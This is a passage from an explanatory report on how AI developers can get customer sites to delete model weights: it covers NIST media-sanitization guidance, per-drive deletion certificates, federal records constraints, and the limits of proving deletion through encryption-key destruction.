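Old data can survive in the hidden part, which in this case is more than large enough to hold Cohere's Command A. Strong magnets erase older disks but don't reliably erase flash. The draft advises against shredding drives for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small space.

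The final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the draft in September 2025. NIST (2025) says that it leaves most technical detail to other standards and expands the advice on destroying keys. A contract that may last five years should therefore require whatever standard is current at the time of deletion.

The draft's certificate covers one drive. It records the maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how the result was checked, and the name, position and signature of the person responsible. Information about backups is optional, but a contract for weights should require it. The developer should receive a certificate for every drive the site has used, including those that failed, so a site that started with 31 drives and replaced two should supply 33.

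A government customer may be unable to delete everything because American law restricts the destruction of federal records. The draft tells agencies to consult their records officers before deleting anything. Prompts and logs may count as records, so the site should store them on separate drives from the weights.

### What destroying a key proves

No certificate can prove that a customer has deleted every copy, because no measurement can rule out a copy stored somewhere else. A hash shows only that a particular file exists. The developer could fill all of a server's storage with random data and ask for it back, which would show that the server had little room left for the weights, but this wouldn't reveal a copy on a drive in another building. NIST's draft similarly points out that if an organisation has lost track of any drives, its certificates show only that it erased the ones it still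 knew about.

Destroying the encryption key avoids part of the problem. It takes a fraction of a second and makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups. But it doesn't rule out copies that somebody decrypted earlier, or a second copy of the key. The draft warns specifically about keys that an organisation has backed up or placed in escrow.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the copy's history. It is strongest for an escrow deposit that nobody has opened, particularly if the key never left a hardware device that can sign a record of the key's destruction. With the three-of-five split key described earlier, destroying three shares is enough to prevent the key from being rebuilt. But issuing new shares each year doesn't change the key, so three forgotten shares from the same earlier year could still unlock the file.

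A copy that has run on an ordinary server is the hardest to withdraw reliably, because an administrator could have saved the decrypted weights at any time. Protected hardware makes saving them much harder. The developer should also encrypt each site's copy with a different key. If sites share a key, the developer must either destroy it everywhere, which cuts off the other sites, or leave it in use elsewhere.

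### Copies left after a contract ends

Very little is public about what happens to frontier weights when a customer stops using them. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is the obvious case to watch, but the official in charge measured progress by the share of work that had moved to other models, and the old files could remain on the drives after that work has moved. Vincent, writing in October, describes the relationship as "sharply fractured" but doesn't mention the installed copies.

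Some of those copies may remain for legitimate reasons. Amazon's classified clouds also serve other agencies, and the appeals court's decision didn't bar Anthropic from working for them. If Anthropic wants a copy deleted, it would have to rely on Amazon. According to NIST's draft, destroying the encryption key may be the only workable way to erase data in cloud storage, because the data's owner can't reach the physical drives.

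A developer has the most influence over deletion before it delivers the weights, and very little once the customer has moved to a competitor. The contract should therefore allow the developer to inspect the site for a year or two after the service ends, and to hold a deposit until the last deletion certificate arrives.
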